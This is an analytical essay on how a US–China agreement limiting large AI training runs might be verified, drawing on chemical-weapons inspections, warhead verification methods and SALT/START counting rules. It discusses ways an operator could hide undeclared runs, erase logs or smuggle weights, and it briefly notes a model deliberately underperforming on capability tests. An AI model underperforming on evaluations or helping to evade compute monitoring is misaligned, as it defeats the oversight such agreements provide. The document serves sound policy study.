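Parts of this could work for AI. Trial inspections at a few data centres would be cheap, and governments could hold them before any agreement existed. An export rule might also help, if both countries sold advanced chips and cloud services only to participants. But poison gas was never an important product for the chemical industry, whereas large training runs are central to an AI company's business. The leading AI companies may have more in common with the drug companies that opposed inspections under the biological weapons treaty than with chemical manufacturers.

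The secretariat would also have to protect the information it collected. Between its October 2025 and March 2026 council sessions, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. A secretariat with the training schedules of every leading AI company would attract at least as much attention from hackers.

### Sorting data centres by risk

Data centres could be inspected according to how much harm each could do, on the model of the schedules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict version of this for training runs. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and not restrict smaller ones. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in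 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

Sixteen chips is a sensible limit for those thresholds but far too low for the running case. At the speed assumed for the slower chip, which is about as fast as an H100, 16 chips would take 18 days to do 10²² FLOP and about 500 years to do 10²⁶. An agreement with the higher threshold could sort sites by how quickly each could complete an undeclared run:

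| Slower chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Possible rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 or more | 29 days or less | inspectors always present |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 29 to 290 days | monthly visits at short notice |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 290 days to 8 years | random selection |
| fewer than 1,000 | more than 8 years | included in a national total |

The chemical rules on notice and frequency would be far too lenient for the two upper tiers. Inspectors who visited twice a year might miss a 29-day training run entirely. With 120 hours' notice, an operator could save a half-trained model, fill the chips with work for customers and resume training after the inspectors left. A chemical company would have to clean its pipes and vessels in that time, and might still leave traces. Inspectors at a data centre would therefore spend much of a visit checking logs and chips.

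National authorities would be useful for collecting declarations and escorting inspectors, but they are a weaker safeguard between rival states. If a government were running a secret project itself, its own authority would be passing the logs to the secretariat, so inspectors would need to compare the original records at the site with what the authority had sent.

### Could training have a general-purpose criterion?

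The agreement could define its scope broadly, as the chemical weapons ban does. It could cover any computation that produces or substantially improves a model, rather than list today's training methods, and count all computations for the same model as one run. A developer then couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting a run among several companies.

The test of purpose would be much harder to apply to AI. Quantity is good evidence of a chemical's purpose, because nobody needs a tonne of sarin for research. The size of a training run doesn't show what the model is for. Governments would also have to agree on which purposes to forbid. The running case avoids both problems by requiring a declaration for every run above the threshold, whatever its purpose.

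Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari make a related objection in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post from an arms control research event in April 2026. Sarin has no civilian use, they point out, but the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. A versatile chemical plant is a closer comparison than sarin, because a cluster is a machine rather than a product. The Convention already covers such plants because of what they could make.

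Inspectors can learn more from a chemical plant's equipment than from an AI cluster's. Making nerve agents safely requires corrosion-resistant vessels, powerful ventilation and a way of treating very poisonous waste, and inspectors can see whether a plant has them. A cluster looks the same whatever it trains. Its hardware does give some indication of scale, which is useful evidence for an agreement about the size of training runs. A large run needs fast connections between the chips, so a site without them would be much better suited to running models for customers than to training them.

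### Lists that go out of date

In March 2018 a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England. The general-purpose criterion already banned such use, but Novichoks weren't on Schedule 1, although a Soviet chemist had revealed the programme in the early 1990s. Members agreed in November 2019 to add them, the first change to the schedules since the Convention began. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning, according to the official text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

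Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an equally slow procedure could leave an AI agreement at least one cycle behind. The two states could keep the definition of a training run in the treaty and put the compute threshold and the tiers in an annex that the secretariat reviews every six months. The threshold could fall automatically by an agreed percentage unless both states objected, so that one side could not block every change. Companies would dislike the uncertainty, but a fixed threshold would become less useful each year.

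### Who would do the inspecting?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, but the gap is certainly large. They add that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. The OPCW has tried to reduce this loss by rehiring some former inspectors and holding sessions in which departing ones pass on what they know.

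The number of inspectors required might be manageable. Suppose two inspectors were on duty every day at each of the ten largest campuses, and pairs of inspectors spent two days a month at each of 100 smaller sites. That would take 12,100 inspector-days a year, compared with the 2,223 that the OPCW spent on industry in 2024. If each inspector worked 200 days a year, about 60 would be enough. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost about $60 million, far less than the price of a single large data centre.

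Most inspectors wouldn't need such salaries, because technicians can count chips and check seals, and auditors can compare records. The posts that would be hard to fill are for experts who can judge from a log whether a job described as customer work was really part of a training run. A dozen of them at $2 million each would cost $24 million. International organisations don't pay that much, but two governments setting up their own secretariat could.

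Choosing the inspectors' nationality would be harder. In the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, two-party agreements used inspectors from the parties themselves in 95% of cases, while agreements with more members relied on an institution's inspectors about half the time. If the United States and China followed the two-party precedent, their engineers would inspect each other's data centres. An engineer who could recognise a disguised training run would also notice an unfamiliar method worth copying, and might well return to an AI company afterwards. The secretariat could reduce that risk by employing teams of mixed nationality and requiring inspectors to wait before working for a developer, though the wait would make the posts even harder to fill.

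## Can a suspect site be inspected without exposing its secrets?

Routine industry inspections go to plants that a country has declared. When one state suspects another of cheating elsewhere, inspectors may have to enter a military base or a secret laboratory, and even an innocent host can have good reasons to keep them out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between inspection and secrecy is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

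### When no deal is possible

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should be able to save money by agreeing on limits that leave the balance between them unchanged. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for their failure, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. They try to explain why states refuse to do this.

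In their model, one state could arm and a rival monitors it. A deal saves them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the rival can use this saving to reward the first state for its restraint. That state will resist the temptation to cheat secretly only if it expects to lose at least as much as it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the saving, λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is a discount for waiting one period. The cheater loses the reward if the monitor catches it or if the effort succeeds, because success reveals the weapon to the rival.

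Ignoring the discount, suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success per period, a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 20%, the monitor needs a 62.5% chance of detecting it. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

An inspector who searches a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. The more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The host expects this, so it refuses inspections that would reveal that much.

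No deal with inspections is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the host can safely allow. In the example, that would happen if detection had to reach 62.5% but the host could safely permit only 50%. The two states could still agree if spies and satellites alone provided enough evidence. If inspections revealed nothing except whether the host was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Limiting what inspectors learn by accident can therefore help an agreement as much as improving their chance of finding a violation.

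Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between inspection and secrecy in the years between the world wars. The British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties of the period did without inspectors.

Iraq after 1991 is a more disputed case. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed his programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and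 Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and Saddam's safety, the 2003 war would have been avoided. That goes too far, because Iraq admitted inspectors the winter before the war, even to palaces, and the United States still invaded.

Domestic politics probably matters more than it does in the 2019 model. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

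### The right to demand an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the boldest attempt to allow inspection of a suspect site while protecting its secrets. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

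The accusing state has to state its concern and provide supporting information, but the Chemical Weapons Convention sets no standard of proof. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), a record of a workshop of 28 experts, says the accusing state doesn't have to reveal its sources. Citizens of the accusing and accused states can't serve on the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, and if the accused state turns the observer away, the final report has to record the refusal.

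The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must do so within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes. The accuser and the accused can't vote. If both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can prevent the Council from blocking the inspection just by staying away.

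The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The table shows the limits for an undeclared site, and the inspection length comes from Tucker.

| Step | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| The OPCW names the site to the host | at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
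| The inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
| The two sides settle any dispute about its boundary | 72 hours after the inspectors reach it |
| The inspectors go inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspection ends | after 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Even with only the minimum notice, a host can keep inspectors outside an undeclared site for five days. At most declared chemical sites, the same rules allow about 39 hours. While they wait at an undeclared site, inspectors can take samples around the edge and check vehicles leaving, though not private cars or people on foot. During one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks. That was a sensible way to look for large equipment such as reaction vessels, but incriminating documents could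 be taken out in a car.

### Covers, closed screens and random rooms

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it keeps hidden is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

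Suppose a base has 40 sensitive rooms and the inspectors may inspect any ten. They have a 25% chance of finding a violation confined to one room, and about a 78% chance if it takes up five. The host can still protect most of its secrets, since 30 rooms stay closed.

Britain tested these methods at its own government facilities. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that some form of access was possible in any building, however sensitive. This is encouraging, because governments tend to assume the opposite about their own secrets. But trial inspections in Britain and elsewhere used teams of about ten people, and a real inspection of a large site could need far more.

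### Why has nobody asked?

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, but had never requested such an inspection to settle the matter.

The Council reviews each inspection afterwards, including whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and can consider making an abuser pay. Even an accurate accusation can backfire if the host removes the evidence during the five days, because inspectors who find nothing will seem to have cleared the host.

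Tucker's workshop gave two other reasons. Information shown to the Council usually reaches member governments and is likely to leak, so an accuser with good intelligence may not want to share it. The accused state can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser, perhaps at a military site the accuser would rather keep closed.

Protection by powerful allies is a less convincing explanation for the lack of requests, because the allies would need 31 votes to stop an inspection. They could more easily block a finding of non-compliance afterwards. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) notes that the Council's other decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so 14 members can prevent such a finding. Trapp, who was a technical adviser in the Convention's negotiations and then spent 13 years at the OPCW,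 describes its governing bodies as polarised since the chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury. A government that expects no finding has less reason to request an inspection.

Members can also raise a concern more gently by asking another state for an explanation, which it must give within ten days. The OPCW can also send technical experts to help a state correct its mistakes. Trapp thinks these methods worked well until the war in Syria. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. But an OPCW fact-finding team was already on its way under a separate mandate, so a challenge inspection would have added less than it might seem.

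Governments rarely explain why they didn't request an inspection, so it is hard to say which reason matters most. The longer countries go without requesting one, the harder it also becomes to do so. The experts at Tucker's workshop thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, but after five years without any, requesting one had already become an extraordinary act. Many countries would take a request as an insult if private talks hadn't come first.

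In the running case, the two states could avoid this by requiring each side to carry out a fixed number of inspections every year. A request would then no longer imply an accusation. The quota would also limit frivolous requests, since a two-party agreement has no neutral council to stop them.

### Can a measurement stay secret?

Managed access works when inspectors don't need to see what the host is hiding. A treaty on dismantling nuclear warheads would be harder to check. Inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead, not a dummy, but the radiation measurements that could prove this would also reveal how the warhead was built.

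Researchers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that makes the full measurement, compares it with an agreed rule and shows only a green or red light. The rule can be a list of attributes, such as containing more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium, but a host could meet that rule with plutonium that had never been in a warhead. The device can instead compare the object with a template, the measurement of a warhead that inspectors already trust to be real, perhaps because they picked it at random from missiles in service.

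Britain and Norway began working on such methods together in 2007. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries build nuclear weapons, so the Norwegians couldn't see real design information. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The inspectors used a prototype information barrier to confirm that the cobalt was present, and they followed the mock warhead through a simulated dismantlement without seeing its supposed design. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access.

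The cobalt made the task easier because it emits two strong gamma rays that a detector can readily recognise, whereas plutonium has a much more crowded spectrum. The inspectors also could not prove that the object was a warhead when they first saw it, so they had to take the host's word for it.

An information barrier also requires both sides to trust a machine that handles secret data. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid this. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

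Their method sends fast neutrons through the warhead to a row of detectors on the other side. Dense parts stop more neutrons than light ones, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead will bring them all to the same total. If that total is about 5,000, a detector that should receive 1,200 neutrons starts at about 3,800, and one that should receive 2,000 starts at about 3,000.

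Neutron counts fluctuate randomly, and the size of the fluctuations could still reveal something about the warhead. The host therefore makes the preloaded counts fluctuate in the same way, following a Poisson distribution. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, and its average is the sum of their averages. The total at every detector then has a spread of about 71 around 5,000, whether it came from 1,200 and 3,800 or from 2,000 and 3,000. A dummy that let 1,500 neutrons through where a real warhead lets 1,200 through would bring the total to 5,300, which exceeds the average by more than four times the normal spread.

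A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a dummy passes. Inspectors guard against this by choosing at random which set of detectors to use on the trusted template and which to use on the object they are testing. A host with one false set has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3% chance over five rounds.

In computer simulations, the method exposed missing or substituted metal in a test object. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a working version and used it to distinguish arrangements of metal cubes. Its detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles and needed no electronics, which removes one place to hide a transmitter or false software. Neither test used a real warhead. An honest host has to position the warhead very carefully, because misalignment can reveal part of its design.

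### Secrets on the same chips

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous for the host where a site holds other military secrets, and where inspectors must look closely to tell forbidden work from permitted work. AI clusters have both problems. The same chips may hold a company's weights, run its training methods and process classified intelligence.

Daley writes in War on the Rocks that a monitor checking a training run might want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what passes between them and what the training job is doing. These details could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres support national security.

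Exposing secrets during an inspection is more dangerous with model weights than with warhead designs, because someone who copies the weights has the model itself, not just a design they would still have to build.

The timetable for chemical challenge inspections would be fast enough to find hidden chips. Five days is about 17% of the time 100,000 of the slower chips would need for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the host would have trouble removing that many chips unnoticed. But the timetable would be far too slow to preserve evidence of what the chips had computed. An operator could erase the logs in minutes, and an employee could take the weights home on a pocket-sized drive in a private car. Logging off the computers would hide the evidence inspectors came for, and Tucker's workshop noted that the OPCW didn't recruit experts in forensic computing. The agreement should therefore treat a large undeclared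 cluster as a violation in itself, so that inspectors don't have to prove what it was used for.

At a declared site with reliable logs, inspectors could check a random sample and leave most of the work secret. A campus of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and an undeclared run at the threshold would use about 8% of them. If inspectors picked 36 chip-hours at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one from that run.

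A single chip-hour of training can look much like other work, so to recognise it, inspectors might need to repeat the computation with the original program, data and weights. A sealed computer inside the data centre could do this and report only whether the result matched the operator's declaration. The declaration would serve the same purpose as the template in a warhead inspection. Baker and colleagues describe a similar check but say that many of the technologies they propose have yet to be built or tested under attack.

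A strict limit on how much data the computer could send out would protect the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1,000 bits a day, smuggling the weights out would take about 22 million years. But 1,000 bits are enough for a 125-character sentence, which could give away a valuable training method.

### What harmless data can reveal

Daley first warns designers of AI agreements about the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. In response, Daley demands "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should use technical means to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on an inspector's promise to ignore other secrets. The host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

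Daley also warns that better analysis can extract more from data that seemed harmless when a state agreed to share them. A series of simple reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and reports of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers, and could store them to analyse years later with more capable AI. Filtering each report separately doesn't prevent this, because the secret may emerge only when a rival combines them.

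In the running case, the parties could reduce this exposure by sharing fewer details and deleting old reports, but the secretariat would then have less evidence for investigating a later suspicion.

The last warning is that domestic opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty left by any filter to demand more proof. If an American senator asked how anyone knew that a sealed computer in China was working properly, the United States might request more data. China would then have to decide whether those data exposed too much, and a stricter filter would give the senator new grounds for doubt. Daley's central claim is that these problems reinforce one another, so solving one can make another worse.

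Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether monitoring of advanced AI computing could be filtered well enough against a hostile state. Progress on warheads has been slow. American and Russian scientists were working on information barriers in the 1990s, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead.

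## What can a treaty count when the thing it limits is hard to see?

American and Soviet negotiators had no trusted way to look inside a warhead, so they had to limit things that were easier to see. They used proxies, which are measurable substitutes for the real concern, and counting rules, which assign a number to a visible object instead of counting what it carries.

### From silos to warheads

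In the first agreement on long-range missiles, SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) of 1972, each side checked compliance only by national technical means, its own satellites and other remote sensors. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo or a submarine in port, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The parties therefore froze launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits as 1,054 silos and up to 710 submarine launch tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads.

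Under SALT I, a silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or ten, so the treaty stopped both sides from building more silos but left them free to put more warheads in each one. The treaty didn't start the competition to add warheads. The United States had not added launchers since 1967, but it was already fitting its missiles with multiple warheads that could hit separate targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. The Soviet Union later did the same. Before the first treaty that cut these forces, each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

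SALT II, signed in 1979, set a separate limit of 1,200 on launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The United States never ratified it, but both sides agreed to observe it. The Soviet Union had tested some types of missile with both single and multiple warheads, and satellites couldn't show which version was in a silo. The treaty therefore counted every launcher for any type of missile that a party had ever tested with multiple warheads. Specialists called this rule "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", after the abbreviation for multiple warheads.

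Counting each missile as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with worked because countries don't rely on untested missiles. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982) cites testimony by Defense Secretary Harold Brown that a new missile needs 20 to 30 test flights, and that the other side could monitor enough of them. But the rule could overcount. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles carrying three warheads each, for a total of 1,650. Because it had tested the type with seven, the rule would count 3,850. Ronald Reagan was then proposing a limit of 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles, so this one type would have exceeded the limit on paper. Lowenthal also pointed out that a country charged for seven warheads per missile would have a reason to load all seven.

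START I, signed in 1991, gave each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, usually the most it had carried in tests. The parties counted launchers and multiplied by that number. The State Department's *START Treaty* contains the text, which closes several loopholes. If a missile made the movements for releasing a warhead during a test, that counted as a warhead even if nothing was released. A country also couldn't hide a large missile's capacity by testing it with one warhead. For most new types, the assigned number had to be at least 40% of the weight the missile could lift, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it and rounded down. A missile that could lift 3,500 kg, with a 150 kg warhead, would count as at least nine warheads.

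New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, counted the actual warheads on each missile instead of using an assigned number. The Arms Control Association explained at the time that the American navy was loading different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type, so a fixed number would have been too high. This more accurate count was possible only because each side let the other's inspectors check a few missiles chosen at random.

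| Treaty | What the parties counted on missiles | How they could check it | Main inaccuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I | launchers | satellites | ignored the number of warheads |
| SALT II | launchers, by type of missile | satellites and observed tests | counted some single-warhead missiles as multiple |
| START I | launchers times an assigned number | the same, plus inspections | ignored differences within a type |
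| New START | warheads actually on missiles | declarations and random inspections | left out warheads in storage |

### The same bomber as ten and as one

The count for bombers, by contrast, was rough under START I and became even less accurate under New START. Under START I, an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A bomber equipped only for bombs and short-range missiles counted as one, although it could carry 16 or more. Under New START, a bomber of either type counted as one warhead.

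A force of 150 American bombers, each with 20 cruise missiles, would carry 3,000 warheads. It would count as 1,500 under START I and 150 under New START. START I applied its reduced count only to the first 150 such bombers, so a 151st would have counted as 20.

The undercount gave both sides a reason to prefer bombers to missiles. A bomber is a poor weapon for a surprise attack because it takes hours to reach its target and its crew can turn back. By the time of New START, neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors counting actual loads would have found none. The negotiators had to choose some number, so they counted each bomber as one warhead, a choice the Congressional Research Service calls arbitrary.

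The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule because it let both countries deploy more weapons than the official limit of 1,550. In an early exchange of figures, Russia declared 1,537 warheads. According to the Federation's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, 76 of these were nominal bomber weapons, which left 1,461 on missiles. The criticism of the headline figure is fair. But as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out, satellites can't count the weapons in a bomber base's storage bunkers, so a more accurate rule would have required inspectors to enter them.

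### Differences that a satellite can see

Counting aircraft by type is difficult when two aircraft share a body but do different jobs. A tanker built from a bomber would count as a bomber unless its owner could show that it no longer was one. SALT II dealt with this through "functionally related observable differences", visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. New paint would not qualify because it doesn't affect what the plane can do, but permanently closing the bomb bay might. The other side also had to be able to verify the difference by national technical means.

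The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers in use as tankers. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project, required it to give them visible differences showing that they could not perform a bomber's mission, within six months of the treaty taking effect. Negotiators made an exception for the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to a Soviet bomber, and agreed to treat it as another type. To distinguish existing heavy bombers with cruise missiles from those without, any externally visible difference was enough, even if it had no effect on the mission.

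### What would an AI agreement count?

Chips are the closest equivalent to silos. Inspectors can count them, but a limit on their number would reward whoever designed faster ones. A limit on electrical power would have a similar weakness, because newer chips do more work per watt. Inspectors can easily read a meter, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell from power use what chips are doing if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise it.

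A threshold in FLOP is closer to what governments care about, but it is harder to check because it depends on reliable logs. A type rule could avoid the need for logs by counting any site capable of large training runs as always training. The campus of 100,000 slower chips would then count as doing more than 12 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, even if it only served customers. Like the Minuteman III's owner, the campus's owner would have little reason to hold back, since the site would be counted as training anyway.

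A better idea is to build data centres with a functionally related difference. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that each group of chips calculates for the model's weights, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside.

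Suppose such a group writes 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at 20 bits each, and so needs an outgoing connection of 2 million bits a second. Gradients for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, come to 8 × 10¹² bits. At that rate, sending them once would take about 46 days, and a long training run normally needs many thousands of exchanges. Even if engineers compressed the data a thousandfold, each exchange would take over an hour.

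Unlike a closed bomb bay, a slow connection isn't visible from space. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and check that nobody replaced them later. Engineers are also learning to train models with fewer exchanges. And the group can lawfully send out text, which another site could use as training data.

### How a threshold loses its meaning

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, an improvement called algorithmic efficiency. A missile warhead doesn't become ten times as destructive when somebody publishes a better method. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. If it improves sixfold each year, the same capability will need about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

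| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years | Slower chips needed to finish in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 96,000 |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 12,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 3,600 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 450 |

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This is a roughly 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The data ended in 2023, measured how well models predict text rather than whether they can do anything dangerous, and largely left out gains from newer methods applied after the initial training. A sixfold reduction each year is above the published range but not implausible for recent years.

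Keeping the connections between groups of chips slow would also become less effective. A group of 128 slower chips would need about 62 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP by itself, so isolating it seems safe. But if training efficiency improved sixfold each year, after three years the group could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today in about 105 days, without exchanging gradients with other groups.

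How much this matters depends on what the two states worry about. If each mainly wants to know how far ahead the other is, as in the running case, a fixed threshold could work for years, because the leading models will probably still need very large training runs. If they fear a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold will eventually miss models that have it. Even in the running case, a state with an unusually efficient secret method could overtake its rival without declaring anything.

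### Compute after the first training

Developers call the initial training of a model pre-training and the later improvements post-training. The definition suggested earlier, which counts all the computation that goes into a model, would cover both. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and decides months later to use another 4 × 10²⁵ on improvements. The total is above the threshold, but the developer has already done two-thirds of the computation by the time it knows this. An agreement that requires advance declarations would need an earlier trigger, perhaps at half the threshold.

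No definition of training covers the compute spent on using a finished model, which developers call inference. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, so a smaller model given more inference compute may match a larger one. More inference compute also allows more copies of a model to run at once. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. If the slower chips achieved a tenth of their maximum speed on this work, the 100,000-chip campus could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough to run a million copies at 50 tokens a second each. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but accept that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference.

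### Can the rule be repaired?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests updating a compute threshold as efficiency improves so that it keeps covering high-risk development. The right rate is hard to choose. If the parties divide the threshold by three every year but efficiency improves sixfold each year, the threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If efficiency only doubles each year, the threshold will be more than three times too low by then, and developers will have to declare many runs that nobody considers dangerous. A falling threshold also covers more organisations, because only a few companies can assemble 96,000 chips for a month, while far more companies and universities could assemble 450. The automatic reduction suggested earlier would therefore depend on the secretariat's six-monthly reviews to correct the rate,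 and the two states might disagree about the evidence.

Limits on several proxies are harder to evade than a limit on one. START I limited launchers, warheads and the total payload that missiles could lift, so a country that put more warheads on each missile came up against another limit. An AI agreement could require a declaration for any run that exceeded a compute threshold or used more than a certain number of connected chips, and separate reports on very large inference sites. Using more proxies means collecting more data and putting more secrets at risk. The proxies can also all fail at once, because better algorithms reduce the compute, chips and power that a given capability requires.

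Capability tests could be a second trigger. A developer would have to declare any model that passed an agreed test, such as one of its ability to attack computer networks, however little compute it had used. Such tests come closest to measuring the real concern, and would catch an efficient model that a FLOP threshold missed. But Scher and Thiergart describe the science of these evaluations as still at an early stage. A developer could also deliberately make a model do badly, and inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the right model.

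A capability test also requires access to the model. The missile rules benefited from test flights that the other side could watch, but a state can test an AI model inside the building where the model was trained. The test would work best on models that a company has released. If a released model performed far better than its declared training seemed to allow, the secretariat would have a specific reason to ask for the logs.

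## What did American and Russian inspectors check on the ground?

Satellites can't count the warheads on a missile inside its silo, so New START relied on inspectors visiting bases to verify its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. They could make only a few visits a year, so each side gave the other a regularly updated list of its missiles and their locations, and had to be ready to show any declared base at short notice. Inspectors could check what they found against the list, and the possibility of a visit encouraged each side to keep its list accurate.

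Mayhew and colleagues call this the lifecycle principle, because the parties follow each weapon from the day it enters the accounts until its owner destroys or converts it. Notifications are much less useful without inspections, since a government can send false ones. In 2023 the US government said most notifications were meant to help each side check the other's compliance, especially when combined with inspections (The Washington Times, 2023).

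### Getting rid of a whole class of missiles

American and Soviet officers first worked this way under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 km, which came to 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

In 1988 inspectors made baseline visits to compare each side's initial list with what was at its bases. Other teams watched crews destroy the missiles and returned to closed bases to confirm the closures. Each side could also inspect listed sites at short notice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quota as 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then ten a year for another five, a total of 185. In the first few years, American inspectors carried out 452 inspections of all these kinds and escorted 270 foreign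 teams, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

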